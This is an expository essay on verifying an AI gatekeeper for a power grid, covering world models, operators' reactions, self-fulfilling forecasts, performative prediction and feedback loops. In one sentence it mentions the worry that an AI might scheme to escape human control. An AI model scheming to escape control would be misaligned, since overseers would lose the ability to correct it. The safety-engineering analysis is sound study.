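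Modelling the environment can be the hardest part of the job. In *Automatically Closing Open Reactive Programs*, Colby, Godefroid and Jagadeesan (1998) worked on software for telephone exchanges, where writing the environment by hand could mean simulating millions of lines of other code. The check misses real errors if the environment model is too narrow, and reports errors that could never happen if it is too broad. Their tool starts from the *most general environment*, which can provide any input at any time. Because these inputs need not depend on the program's earlier outputs, this environment covers every possible reaction to the program, including the reactions of someone who has studied it for months.

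An economist modelling the ten sites could hold requests at last year's level and still get a neat solution. A verification engineer would have to state which requests might arrive and allow for all of them. Whoever builds the gatekeeper's model can choose its boundary, as the economist can, but needs a reason for leaving each quantity outside it.

### A test for what the model may take as given

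A modeller may treat a quantity as given only if changing the gatekeeper's policy would not change it enough to affect the safety specification.

Suppose the model shows that the load on a line will stay at least *m* megawatts below its limit. Write *q*(*π*) for the value of some quantity under policy *π*, and suppose that each unit of *q* changes the load by *k* megawatts. If the modeller measured *q* under an old policy *π*₀, the quantity can stay outside the model when

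*k* |*q*(*π*) − *q*(*π*₀)| < *m*

for every policy *π* that the gatekeeper might adopt. Small effects add up, however. With a margin of 5 MW, three quantities that each raise the load by 2 MW pass one at a time and fail together, so the modeller has to compare their combined effect with the margin. If the specification limits the probability of an overload, the same comparison applies to the change in that probability.

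A gatekeeper's decisions don't affect cloud cover, but they can affect price, depending on the gatekeeper's size. In the formula that Hirth fitted to German prices, price rises with the cube of the demand left over after wind and solar. If that demand is 30,000 MW in a given hour, a gatekeeper that adds 50 MW of demand raises the price by about 0.5%, which is unlikely to make a factory reschedule. One that adds 3,000 MW raises it by about a third, so its model has to calculate price and load together. Even a small gatekeeper can have a large effect on a local price, such as the price a system operator pays to relieve one congested line.

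Flexible and firm load need to be tested separately. The ten flexible sites respond to the gatekeeper, so their consumption fails the test. The 70 MW of firm load passes over a few hours, because households have no dealings with the gatekeeper. Over several years it might fail too, because if the gatekeeper only restricts sites registered as flexible, the owner of a new factory has a reason to register it as firm. Whether firm load passes therefore depends on how long the guarantee is supposed to last.

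A gatekeeper's decisions can change how much the system has in reserve, meaning the plants and batteries that stand ready for a sudden loss of supply. If a gatekeeper refuses to let an empty 10 MW battery charge in the afternoon, the system operator has 10 MW less to call on in the evening. A model that lists the battery as a constant 10 MW of reserve will be wrong because of the gatekeeper's own refusal.

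Operators' requests are the clearest example of an input that the model cannot take as given, because the sharing rule determines whether sites have a reason to inflate them. The need behind the requests does not depend on the rule, so the modeller can take need as given and derive the requests from it, the same kind of swap the economist makes with the labour market.

The model also has to keep track of the gatekeeper's past decisions. Suppose the load is 90 MW because four flexible sites are running. Perhaps only four had work to do, or six did and the gatekeeper postponed two of them. The line carries the same current in both cases, but in the second, 10 MW of postponed load is still to come. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learned models that predict the consequences of actions, makes a similar distinction between models sufficient for their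 task and models sufficient for safety. Two histories may lead to the same prediction of how well a system performs, yet differ in something the system needs to know to choose a safe action.

### An argument that no guarantee is possible

A sceptic can turn the demand for closure against the whole idea of a guaranteed gatekeeper:

1. A guarantee covers only what the world model represents.
2. Some effects that matter for safety run through other parties' responses to the gatekeeper.
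3. So the world model must represent the gatekeeper.
4. Nothing can contain a complete model of itself.
5. So no guarantee is possible.

With one exception, a gatekeeper's verdicts are only as good as the model it uses, however carefully engineers build it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) make this point in *Models are Central to AI Assurance* about guards that check a self-driving car's actions. The exception is guarantees about the gatekeeper's own outputs. An engineer who knows nothing about electricity can prove that a program never admits more than six sites, but proving that six sites are safe requires a model of the line.

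The premise about other parties' responses is true of any gatekeeper whose decisions matter to firms, as the redispatch markets and connection queues showed. The first difficulty is defining what it means to "represent the gatekeeper".

### Representing a policy without its inner workings

In the formal definition that Dalrymple and colleagues give, the policy and the world model are separate objects. A policy *π* takes the history of observations and actions and returns probabilities for the next action. The world model is a function

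*m*: *S* × *A* → sets of probability distributions over *O* × *S*,

where *S* is the set of possible states, *A* the set of actions and *O* the set of observations. Given the present state and an action, it returns the distributions that might govern what comes next. The verifier receives *π* and *m* as two inputs and works out what happens when they run together. No copy of the gatekeeper has to sit inside the world model.

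This arrangement doesn't fully capture reflexivity, because *m* depends on the action, but operators also respond to the rule behind it. Suppose one gatekeeper deals with overloads by stopping whichever site started last, another picks a site at random, and at five o'clock both stop the same site. The action is the same, but operators under the last-started rule will start earlier tomorrow. The definition can cover this if the modeller includes operators' expectations in the state *S*, so that each refusal changes those expectations. If the gatekeeper publishes its rule, the modeller can treat publication as its first action.

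Operators form expectations about the gatekeeper's inputs and outputs. An operator choosing when to start wants to know which requests succeed. The gatekeeper may be a neural network with billions of parameters, but these affect the operator only through the approvals and refusals they produce. If the full pattern of decisions is too complicated to write down, a bound such as "never more than six sites at once" may be enough.

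### Description, prediction and the larger machine

The claim that nothing can contain a complete model of itself is true for some kinds of model and false for others.

*Strong Determinism vs. Computability* explains that a finite system can contain a description of itself detailed enough to run a simulation from, but not a physical replica, because it cannot contain itself as a proper part. The mathematician John von Neumann, who studied self-reproducing machines, saw that a system can hold such a description if somebody supplies it from outside, but in general cannot obtain one by inspecting itself. This is no obstacle for a gatekeeper, because its developers already have its code.

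Computer science has a precise result behind this. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) restates Kleene's recursion theorem. Write *φₑ* for the function that program *e* computes. For any computable procedure *f* that turns every program into another program, there is some *e* for which

*φₑ* = *φ*₍f(e)₎,

meaning that *e* and its transformed version behave identically. Now let *f* turn any text into a program that prints that text. The theorem guarantees a program that prints its own source code. An English version of the trick is the instruction *Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"*. Anyone who carries it out produces the instruction itself.

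Svozil (2016), in *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation*, uses the recursion theorem to show that a system capable of universal computation can hold a complete theory of itself, but warns that some of the system's behaviour will still be impossible to predict.

*Diagonalizing Through the ω-Chain* (Sung, 2026) considers a machine that has *T* steps to decide whether it will itself halt within *T* steps. In general it runs out of time, because it has to simulate all *T* steps and then needs at least one more to give the answer. A machine with a much larger limit can run the simulation, so engineers can check a gatekeeper before deployment, when more time is available. A program that must answer each request within a second could first be examined for a week in a data centre. Sung's result also assumes an arbitrary machine with no structure to exploit, whereas engineers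 can design a gatekeeper to be easy to check. For example, they can check a counter that stops at six without simulating every hour of the year.

A larger machine does not remove every limit. Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, studied devices that make predictions about a universe they are part of and proved, whatever the laws of physics, that no such device can predict everything without error. The ten identical sites that wait for the gatekeeper's forecast are a simple case: whether or not it announces an overload, they respond in a way that makes the announcement wrong. Extra computing power is useless here, since the sites act after the answer arrives. (Other mixes of sites do allow a forecast that stays true after they respond, known as a fixed point.)

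The gatekeeper can still predict that the load will be between 70 and 120 MW, however the sites react. The sceptic's argument fails because it assumes that a guarantee against overloads requires a complete prediction, when it requires only a reliable upper bound. But 120 MW is too high for this line, so the gatekeeper has to lower the upper bound by admitting fewer sites.

### The cost of allowing for every response

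Replacing a prediction with a set of possible responses is called *nondeterminism*. It differs from randomness because the model assigns no probabilities to the responses. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour this way. The world model would specify a set of possible behaviours for each person, and the verifier would check the safety specification against every combination. A wide enough set covers people who ignore, misunderstand or try to exploit the gatekeeper.

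If any site the gatekeeper admits to the 100 MW line may run in any hour, for any reason, the gatekeeper has to plan for all of them running at once. The line has room for only six, so the gatekeeper has to turn away four of the ten.

How much this wastes depends on how the sites behave. Suppose each site has work in one hour out of five and decides independently when to run. If the gatekeeper admitted all ten, seven or more would run together for about eight hours a year. Admitting only six prevents this overload, but the flexible sites then use an average of only 6 MW of the 30 MW available to them, and four firms get nothing.

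Now suppose each site still runs one hour in five, but all ten follow the same price signal and so run at the same time. Admitting them all would overload the line for about 1,750 hours a year, even though each site's own records would look the same as before. The six-site limit holds in both cases, which is useful because a gatekeeper's forecasts and rules can cause sites to act together.

The limit still depends on the assumptions that no site can draw more than 5 MW, that the sites without permission stay off, and that firm load never exceeds 70 MW. Fuses and switches can enforce the first two, which is safer than predicting what the sites' operators will do.

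In more complicated settings, a model that allows for every possible behaviour can make verification useless. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, consider a self-driving car in rush-hour traffic. A model in which other drivers might do anything would produce many false warnings about dangers that could never occur. If every manoeuvre appears to risk a crash, the verifier can approve none.

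Restricting more can also make a system less safe. Bloomfield and Rushby note that automatic emergency braking can stop a car unnecessarily and cause a rear-end collision. On the grid, low load can push voltage too high. Suppose the line in the example needed at least 80 MW of load to keep its voltage down. If the six admitted sites were free to run or not, the load could be anywhere from 70 to 100 MW, and granting more permissions would not satisfy the specification. The gatekeeper would need two sites that were obliged to run.

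The gatekeeper can fix this by adding assumptions that narrow the set of responses. For example, eight of the ten sites might form four pairs, with each pair sharing a crew that can staff only one site at a time. Then at most six sites can run at once, four from the pairs plus the other two, so the gatekeeper can admit all ten. But the number of crews must now pass the test for treating a quantity as given, and it may fail, because an owner whose site has permission to run has more reason to hire a second crew.

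Colby and colleagues expected engineers to mix the two approaches by carefully modelling the parts they understand and letting the tool supply a general environment for the rest. Dalrymple and colleagues likewise allow stronger models for engineered systems than for social behaviour. A grid gatekeeper could use exact equations for the current on a line and broad sets of possible decisions for the firms connected to it.

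### A gatekeeper that keeps learning

A proof about a policy applies to the version the verifier examined. If the gatekeeper goes on learning after deployment, its inputs and outputs change, and the certificate may describe a program that no longer exists. According to Seshia and colleagues, engineers can either account for future changes in the learner when they verify it or repeat the verification as the system changes.

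Accounting for future changes means proving that a property holds for every policy the learner could reach. The line's gatekeeper might learn which sites should get priority, while separate, fixed code prevents it from admitting a seventh site. The proof of that limit holds however much the gatekeeper learns, but if seven sites would have been fine, the gatekeeper can never discover this.

Repeating the verification allows larger changes, but each version must be checked before it goes live. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a limited period, after which operations shut down or move to a safe mode unless the verifier has approved it again. Checking the new code is not enough, because the world model may need to change too. A gatekeeper that has admitted six sites for a year without trouble has no record of how operators behave when it admits seven. If the engineers verify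 the new limit against last year's behaviour, they repeat the original mistake of assuming that operators will behave the same way after the gatekeeper changes.

### Operators who model the gatekeeper

Operators may use their own AI systems to try to predict what the gatekeeper will approve. The gatekeeper's prediction of a site then depends on the site's prediction of the gatekeeper, and so on without end. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) shows that predictions can be consistent despite this regress. Its agents treat themselves as part of the world and predict their own actions along with everything else. If the true description of the world, including the agents, is among the hypotheses an agent starts with, its predictions converge to the truth, even when the future differs from the past.

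The condition is hard to meet in general. Meulemans and colleagues do so with idealised agents that consider every computable universe, which no real computer could do. Accurate prediction also does not guarantee safety. Each agent settles into the behaviour that is best for it given its own beliefs, and ten operators could predict one another correctly while still overloading a line.

They also point out, more relevantly for real gatekeepers, that AI agents built from the same base model tend to behave alike in similar situations. If ten operators bought their software from one company, a modeller who assumed they decided independently could be as wrong as in the case where every site followed the same price.

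*Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) proves that no two devices can strongly infer each other, which means roughly that they cannot both work out whatever the other would conclude. A gatekeeper can avoid having to out-predict operators by committing to a rule first. The six-site limit then holds even if operators predict the gatekeeper perfectly, because its proof does not depend on what they know. The regress of mutual prediction returns only if the gatekeeper is to admit more sites based on a forecast of their behaviour.

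Clever operators make omissions more dangerous. If a modeller forgets that a site could register twice and get two permissions, a careless operator may never notice, but one looking for extra capacity probably will. The modeller must therefore ask which assumptions someone could profit from breaking, as well as which are likely to fail by accident.

### Is the world too complex to model?

Dalrymple and colleagues answer a related objection, that the world is too complex for anyone to model accurately enough. Part of their answer is that a model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step, a policy that is provably safe according to the model will remain safe for *n* steps with probability at least

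(1 − *ε*)ⁿ.

A gatekeeper that decides every half hour takes 17,520 steps a year. With *ε* at one in a million, the chance of a violation could be as high as 1.7% a year. To keep that chance below one in ten thousand a year, *ε* would have to be about six in a billion. Engineers would need roughly 30,000 years of error-free records to establish that figure at 95% confidence, even if operators never changed their behaviour. Reflexivity makes the records even less useful, because *ε* may rise when the gatekeeper starts work. For targets this strict, the assurance has to come mostly from physics and enforced limits such as fuses.

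They also argue that an AI would need an accurate picture of the world to carry out complicated plans reliably, so if AI is capable enough to be a serious danger, sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This may be a good reply to the worry that an AI will scheme to escape human control. It does little for the gatekeeper's problem, because ten sites can overload a line by accident even if nobody has an accurate model.

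Their most general reply is that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is right, and it applies to reflexivity as much as to complexity. An engineer who relies on testing also assumes something about how firms will respond, usually without writing it down. But this only shows that the alternatives share the problem. The guarantee still depends on the assumptions about operators, which someone has to check.

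That is a reason to choose assumptions that are easy to monitor. Seshia and colleagues recommend designing systems around conditions that are sufficient for safety and that the system can monitor efficiently as it runs, even if those conditions are stricter than necessary. A meter can detect within seconds that a site is drawing more than 5 MW, but detecting that ten sites no longer decide independently could take weeks of records, and the line might overload several times before then.

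## Forecasts that stay true after they are acted on

If ten sites are identical, they all start or stop at the same value, so their response can make any forecast the gatekeeper publishes wrong. If operators differ in how much risk they accept, their combined response is more gradual, and some forecast may still be correct after they react to it. In the 1950s, economists worked out when this happens while debating whether anyone could forecast an economy publicly.

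### The result of Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that any authoritative economic forecast would change what businesses did and so make itself wrong. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's *Performative Prediction* (2023) describes two papers that answered him in 1954, one by Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani on prices and one by Herbert Simon on elections, where a published poll may draw voters towards the leader or the underdog. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished a private prediction, which cannot affect events, from a public one, which can, and asked when a public prediction could still come true.

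For the line with ten flexible sites, write *R*(*L*) for the load that results when the gatekeeper publishes a forecast of *L* megawatts. This function is the *response map*. A forecast *L*\* survives its own publication if

*R*(*L*\*) = *L*\*,

which makes it a *fixed point* of the response map. The 1954 result is that at least one fixed point exists if *R* is continuous and bounded. Continuous means that a small change in the forecast never makes the load jump.

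The proof in one dimension is short. The load on the line always lies between 70 MW, when no flexible site runs, and 120 MW, when all ten do. Let *g*(*L*) = *R*(*L*) − *L* be the forecast's error. The error is zero or positive at *L* = 70, because the load cannot be lower, and zero or negative at *L* = 120, because the load cannot be higher. A continuous function that goes from zero or positive to zero or negative must equal zero somewhere, and where *g* is zero the forecast is correct. Simon made the argument with a drawing. A pencil line drawn from the left side of a square to the right side without lifting the pencil must touch the diagonal.

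A real gatekeeper would publish many numbers at once, perhaps one for each half hour of the next day, and a high forecast for five o'clock might shift load to six. Simon, Grunberg and Modigliani used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem for such cases, which states that a continuous map from a closed, bounded region without holes or dents into itself leaves at least one point unmoved.

Now suppose that the share of sites that run is (120 − *L*)/50. At a forecast of 70 MW every site runs, at 120 MW none does, and the share falls steadily in between. The load is then

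*R*(*L*) = 70 + 50 × (120 − *L*)/50 = 190 − *L*,

which equals *L* only at 95 MW. If the gatekeeper publishes 80 MW, eight sites run and the load is 110 MW. If it publishes 110 MW, two sites run and the load is 80 MW. If it publishes 95 MW, five sites run and the load is 95 MW.

The theorem guarantees that a consistent forecast exists but gives no method for finding one. The philosopher Roger Buck read it as a claim that a forecaster who keeps adjusting for people's reactions will eventually reach a consistent forecast. Grunberg and Modigliani replied in *Reflexive Prediction* (1965) that he had misunderstood the theorem; whether repeated adjustment leads to a consistent forecast is a separate question from whether one exists.

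### What the forecaster has to know

To calculate the 95 MW directly, the gatekeeper needs the whole response map, including how many operators believe its forecasts. Suppose that five of the ten sites ignore the forecast and always run, while the other five respond as before. The load becomes

95 + 25 × (120 − *L*)/50 = 155 − *L*/2.

If the gatekeeper still publishes a forecast of 95 MW, the load will now be 107.5 MW, well over the line's limit. The consistent forecast is now about 103.3 MW.

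Grunberg and Modigliani claimed only that correct public prediction is possible wherever correct private prediction is. They wrote in their conclusion, which Rochberg (1967) reproduces in *Some Comments on the Problem of Self-Affecting Predictions*, that private prediction remained the major difficulty. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, objects that the forecaster in their model must know every equation, including the one for belief, and so might never find the correct forecast even if it exists. Finding it is the more serious problem for a new gatekeeper, because nobody has a record of how far operators will trust the gatekeeper.

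In a model of trade under uncertainty, Jordan's *On the predictability of economic events* (1980) found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data, even when the economy is otherwise well behaved.

### When no forecast is consistent

Suppose the gatekeeper may publish only one word each hour: "free" if the line will have room for another site, or "full" if it won't. If it publishes "free", all ten sites run and bring the load to 120 MW, so the forecast is wrong. "Full" is also wrong, because no site runs when they read it and the load stays at 70 MW, which leaves room on the line. The theorem does not help, because the gatekeeper cannot publish a forecast between "free" and "full".

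This does not depend on how unpredictable the sites are. *Fixed points and free will* gives the example of a program that reads a 0 or 1 and prints the other. Anyone with the source code knows what it will print for each input, but nobody can give it a correct prediction of its own output.

Publishing a number instead of a word does not help with the ten identical sites, because their load drops by 50 MW at the 100 MW threshold. Thresholds are common wherever people act on predictions, although Grunberg and Modigliani thought the world normally met their conditions. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) mentions school counsellors who give extra attention to students whose predicted probabilities fall below a fixed cutoff. A gatekeeper that approves or refuses requests adds thresholds of its own.

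The physicist John Barrow made a more sweeping objection in a letter to *Times Higher Education*. He wrote that Brouwer's theorem cannot apply to discrete things like choices, so Simon's argument was invalid. Barrow is strictly right, since a site either runs or does not, but how much this matters depends on how far the load drops at each step. Suppose ten sites stop one after another as the forecast rises, each cutting the load by 5 MW, and the load drops from 98 MW to 93 MW as the forecast passes 97.5 MW. No forecast is exactly right, but one just below 97.5 MW is wrong by only about half a megawatt. With 5 MW steps, the best forecast is never wrong by more than about 2.5 MW, which a modest safety margin can cover. If the ten sites are identical, they all stop at once, the load drops by 50 MW, and the best forecast is wrong by 20 MW.

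*Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* (*Inquiry*, 1982) makes a different criticism, holding that the main burden of Simon's proof is not mathematical. This also applies to gatekeepers. The mathematics is short, but whether the operators on a particular line respond gradually is an empirical question.

### Graded and randomised verdicts

A gatekeeper can sometimes restore consistency by changing what it announces, for example by publishing a probability. Suppose it announces a chance *c* that the line will overload, and each site independently runs with probability 1 − *c*. The line overloads if seven or more sites run, and the chance of that changes smoothly with *c*, so a consistent value must exist. That value is about 39.5%, because each site told of that risk runs with probability 60.5%, and seven or more then run in about 39.5% of hours. This works only because the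 sites respond gradually to the announced probability. If all ten stopped at an announced risk of 20%, the chance of overload would again jump at that point.

Randomising the forecast works even when the sites respond with a jump. Perdomo proves that some randomised forecaster is correct on average for any response, however abrupt, as long as the outcome is bounded, and gives efficient ways to learn one from data. For the ten identical sites, the gatekeeper could publish a figure just under 100 MW in 60% of hours, chosen at random, and a figure just over 100 MW in the rest. All ten sites run in the first case and none in the second, so the average load is

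0.6 × 120 + 0.4 × 70 = 100 MW,

which matches the average forecast. For the line this is useless. The forecast is wrong by 20 or 30 MW every hour, and the line overloads in 60% of them.

It is better to randomise between sites. Each hour, the gatekeeper picks six of the ten at random, tells them "free", and tells the other four "full". The six sites run and the load is exactly 100 MW. Both messages are true, since the line had room for the six and has none for a seventh. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes a navigation system that recommends the same back road to everyone leaving a concert, and so many drivers take it that it stops being the fastest route. The same idea would help there, since sending drivers different ways could keep both roads moving.

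### Consistent forecasts that are unsafe

A forecast can remain correct after everyone has reacted to it and still predict an overload. Suppose the firm load rises from 70 to 82 MW, and the sites go back to the gradual response. The load is then 82 + 120 − *L* = 202 − *L*, so the consistent forecast is 101 MW. When the gatekeeper publishes this forecast, an average of 3.8 sites run and the line carries the predicted 101 MW, which is 1 MW over its limit.

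For a firm load of *F* megawatts, the consistent forecast is (*F* + 120)/2, which exceeds the 100 MW limit once *F* is above 80. The sites reduce their flexible load as the line fills, but only by half a megawatt for each extra megawatt of firm load. The gatekeeper could bring the average load down to 100 MW by publishing a forecast of 102 MW, but that forecast would be false, and whether a gatekeeper should steer operators this way is a separate question. It could also admit only three sites, which would keep the load at or below 97 MW.

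Even the forecast of 95 MW, which looks safe, may hide a risk if it is only an average. If each of the ten sites decides by tossing a coin, the average load is 95 MW, but seven or more sites run in about 17% of hours. A safety specification that limits the chance of an overload requires the whole distribution of loads to be acceptable, which a correct average does not establish.

A consistent forecast can still be far from what would have happened without it. *Predicting perverse donors* describes a donor who has written a cheque for £1 million but asks the recipient to predict the gift, and then gives £1 less than the prediction. The only correct prediction is zero. If the donor instead gives £1 more, up to a maximum of £2 million, the only correct prediction is £2 million. In both cases the tiny reaction to the forecast determines the result, and the original cheque makes no difference.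 Real donors and operators are rarely so sensitive to forecasts. The danger is greater when a forecast suggests a completely different plan, for example when an owner closes a company after hearing that it will make no profit next year.

### Refusals that confirm themselves

Some systems have several forecasts that would each stay true if acted on. Suppose a region has 100 MW of reserve, and developers want to build ten data centres, each with a 20 MW battery that would add to the reserve. The gatekeeper forecasts the reserve in three years. It refuses every project if it forecasts 150 MW or less, because new demand would be too risky, and approves them all if it forecasts 250 MW or more. Between those levels, the share it approves rises steadily.

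A forecast that the reserve will be 100 MW leads the gatekeeper to refuse every project, so the reserve stays at 100 MW. A forecast of 300 MW leads it to approve them all, and their batteries raise the reserve to 300 MW. Both forecasts are correct, and so is a forecast of 200 MW, which leads the gatekeeper to approve half the projects, whose batteries add 100 MW to the original 100 MW.

A gatekeeper that starts with the low forecast will find it correct every time. Its records will show an accurate model and a series of refusals that look prudent, but they won't show that the region could have had three times the reserve. Measuring the existing reserve more precisely would not help, because the measurements are already right.

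*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) reviews similar cases from other fields. A bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A model that predicts a patient's death may lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment. In both cases the decision helps to cause the predicted outcome. When a bank refuses applicants outright, it also never learns whether they would have repaid, so it trains later models only on approved loans. A gatekeeper's refusals can have both effects, since they can keep reserves low and they leave no record of how the refused projects would have performed.

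The slope of the response map helps show when more than one fixed point is possible. If raising the forecast by 1 MW always raises the outcome by less than 1 MW, or lowers it, then the error *R*(*L*) − *L* falls as *L* rises and can cross zero only once. The flexible sites meet this condition because they avoid busy hours. In the reserve example, each extra megawatt in the forecast raises the reserve by 2 MW over the middle of the range, which is steep enough for the error to cross zero three times.

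Palacio-Vera describes the behaviour behind the two patterns. "Hermits" do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a traffic jam. "Trackers" do what they expect others to do, like depositors in a bank run. When a group has enough hermits, whether a public forecast can be correct depends mainly on whether the forecaster could predict the outcome privately. In a group of only trackers, a forecast that everyone believes can come true even when a correct private prediction was impossible, so the main obstacle is the forecaster's credibility. Sites competing for room on a line are hermits, but developers who build only where they expect others to build would be trackers. When several forecasts would each come true if published, somebody has to choose between them on grounds other than accuracy.

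### Stable policies and optimal policies

*Performative prediction* is the branch of machine learning that studies predictions that change the data they are about. It extends these ideas from single forecasts to whole models, and its definitions also apply to a gatekeeper's policy. Let *D*(*θ*) be the data that arises while policy *θ* is in force, and let Risk(*θ*, *D*) be the average loss, such as cost or forecast error, that policy *θ* would incur on data *D*.

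A policy *θ* is *performatively stable* if, for every alternative *θ*′,

Risk(*θ*, *D*(*θ*)) ≤ Risk(*θ*′, *D*(*θ*)).

It is *performatively optimal* if, for every alternative *θ*′,

Risk(*θ*, *D*(*θ*)) ≤ Risk(*θ*′, *D*(*θ*′)).

A policy is stable if no alternative would do better on the data the policy itself produces, and optimal if no alternative would do better when each policy is judged on the data it would itself produce. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that neither property implies the other in general. Two invented choices, with costs in millions of pounds a year, illustrate this.

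| Policy in force | Its cost | Cost of the alternative, judged on the same data |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse all new projects | 10 | 30 (approve all) |
| Approve all new projects | 2 | 8 (refuse all) |
| Inspect sites for excess load | 2 | 0 (stop inspecting) |
| Do not inspect | 10 | 5 (start inspecting) |

Refusing all new projects is stable. With only 100 MW of reserve, approval looks three times as expensive, because the data shows new demand arriving without new batteries. But refusal is not optimal, because approval would cost only £2 million once the batteries were running.

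Inspection is optimal but not stable. While the gatekeeper inspects, sites keep to their limits, so its data contains no violations and stopping appears to save £2 million. A team that regularly retrained the gatekeeper on recent data might well remove the inspections. Sites would then start to exceed their limits, and the cost would rise to £10 million.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that stability is easy to check. Engineers collect data under the present policy and see whether any other policy would do better on that data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data at a stable point never gives engineers a reason to change the policy that produced it. Optimality is harder to check, because engineers can generally learn little from one policy's data about how others would perform once deployed. They need a model of how the system responds, or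 experiments with other policies, and a failed experiment can overload a power line.

A stable forecast can be the worst available. Perdomo constructs a case in which an event happens with a probability one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise. A forecaster that switches at random between 50% and just above 50% is correct on average, but the event then happens about half the time, so the mean squared error is about 0.25, the highest possible here. A forecast of zero would have a mean squared error of only 0.01, because it would make the event happen just 1% of the time and so make the outcome easy to predict.

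### Does a cap make forecasting unnecessary?

Someone who wants to keep the line safe might object that if the gatekeeper can enforce a cap of six sites, there is no need to know what the operators would have done.

This is correct for that line in that hour. The cap keeps the load within the limit, whereas a consistent forecast of 101 MW does not. But the cap still depends on a forecast of firm load. With 82 MW of firm load, the line has room for only three sites.

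The four excluded operators also still want power. They may inflate their next requests, as in the earlier sharing example, run in an hour when the cap does not apply, or move their work elsewhere. Suppose each firm owns a second plant on a neighbouring line, which also has a limit of 100 MW and is carrying 85 MW. If each moves its 5 MW of work there, the neighbouring line will carry 105 MW and be overloaded, even though the cap worked as intended on the first line.

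If the gatekeeper also caps the second line, the firms might run diesel generators on their own sites. This would keep both lines within their limits but pollute the air. The safety specification determines which of these effects the gatekeeper must consider. Caps on both lines may be enough if the specification covers only the lines, but if it also covers air quality, the gatekeeper must either limit the generators or predict how much the firms will use them.

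## When repeated decisions settle and when they oscillate

With an exact model of how the ten sites respond to its forecasts, the gatekeeper could calculate the consistent forecast of 95 MW and publish it immediately. Without such a model, the obvious method is to publish a forecast, measure the resulting load, and publish that load as the next forecast.

The method fails on this line. When the gatekeeper publishes a forecast of *L*, the load is 190 − *L*, so a forecast of 70 MW leads to a load of 120 MW. The gatekeeper then publishes 120 MW, every site stays off, and the load is 70 MW. The forecasts alternate between 70 and 120 MW indefinitely, and the line is 20 MW over its limit every other hour.

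A gatekeeper that publishes the average of its old forecast and the new observation does much better. After the first hour it publishes (70 + 120)/2 = 95 MW. That forecast is correct, so it stays there. Whether forecasts settle or oscillate therefore depends on both how operators respond and how the gatekeeper uses its observations.

### Loop gain

The *loop gain* is how much the system's response changes per unit change in the forecast or policy. For the line, it is the steepness of the response map. Write *L*\* for the consistent forecast and suppose that

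*R*(*L*) = *L*\* + *s*(*L* − *L*\*),

where *s* is the slope. If the first forecast is wrong by *e*, the load differs from *L*\* by *se*. That load becomes the next forecast, which is therefore wrong by *se*. The one after is wrong by *s*²*e*, and after *t* updates the error is *sᵗe*. It shrinks towards zero if the gain, |*s*|, is below 1. When *s* is negative, as it is for sites that avoid busy hours, the forecasts land alternately above and below *L*\*.

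The table shows three versions of the line, each with a consistent forecast of 95 MW and a first forecast of 90 MW. The load must stay between 70 and 120 MW.

| Forecast (MW) | Slope −0.5 | Slope −1 | Slope −1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 2nd | 97.5 | 100 | 102.5 |
| 3rd | 93.8 | 90 | 83.8 |
| 4th | 95.6 | 100 | 111.9 |
| 5th | 94.7 | 90 | 70 |
| 6th | 95.2 | 100 | 120 |
| 7th | 94.9 | 90 | 70 |

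With a slope of −1.5, even a small initial error grows until the forecasts alternate between the same two extremes as before. A slope this steep means the operators are more alike. All ten sites run when the forecast is below about 78 MW, and none run when it is above about 112 MW.

The response need not be a straight line. If some number *g* below 1 satisfies

|*R*(*L*) − *R*(*L*′)| ≤ *g* |*L* − *L*′|

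for every pair of forecasts, mathematicians call *R* a *contraction*. A contraction has exactly one fixed point, and repeated updates approach it from any starting forecast. The gatekeeper can also tell how close it is. Each move is at most *g* times the one before, so all the moves still to come add up to at most *g*/(1 − *g*) times the last one. If the forecast has just moved by 2 MW, the consistent forecast is within 2 MW when *g* is 0.5, but it could be 18 MW away when *g* is 0.9.

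Updates can settle at a level that is unsafe for the line. In the earlier case where five sites ignored the forecast, the slope was −0.5, so the updates settled, but at 103.3 MW.

When the slope is positive, successive forecasts move in one direction instead of oscillating. In the earlier example of ten proposed data centres, where reserve forecasts of 100, 200 and 300 MW were all consistent, the slope is 2 over the middle of the range. A gatekeeper that starts at 190 MW and publishes each observed reserve as its next forecast goes to 180, 160 and 120 MW, then settles at 100 MW. If it starts at 210 MW, it settles at 300 MW. A 20 MW difference in the first forecast therefore determines whether the region gets its data centres, and there is no oscillation to alert anyone to the problem.

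### Real-time electricity prices

The same loop appears when a system operator sets prices from recent demand. Roozbehani, Dahleh and Mitter (2011), in *Volatility of Power Grids under Real-Time Pricing*, modelled a market that passes wholesale prices straight on to consumers. The system operator knows what generators charge but not what power is worth to each consumer. It therefore assumes that demand in the next interval will equal demand in the last one, and sets the price at the cost of producing one more unit at that level of output. Consumers see the new price and adjust. In symbols,

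*λ*(*t* + 1) = *c*′(*d*(*λ*(*t*))),

where *λ*(*t*) is the price in interval *t*, *d*(*λ*) is demand at that price, and *c*′(*x*) is the cost of one more unit when output is *x*.

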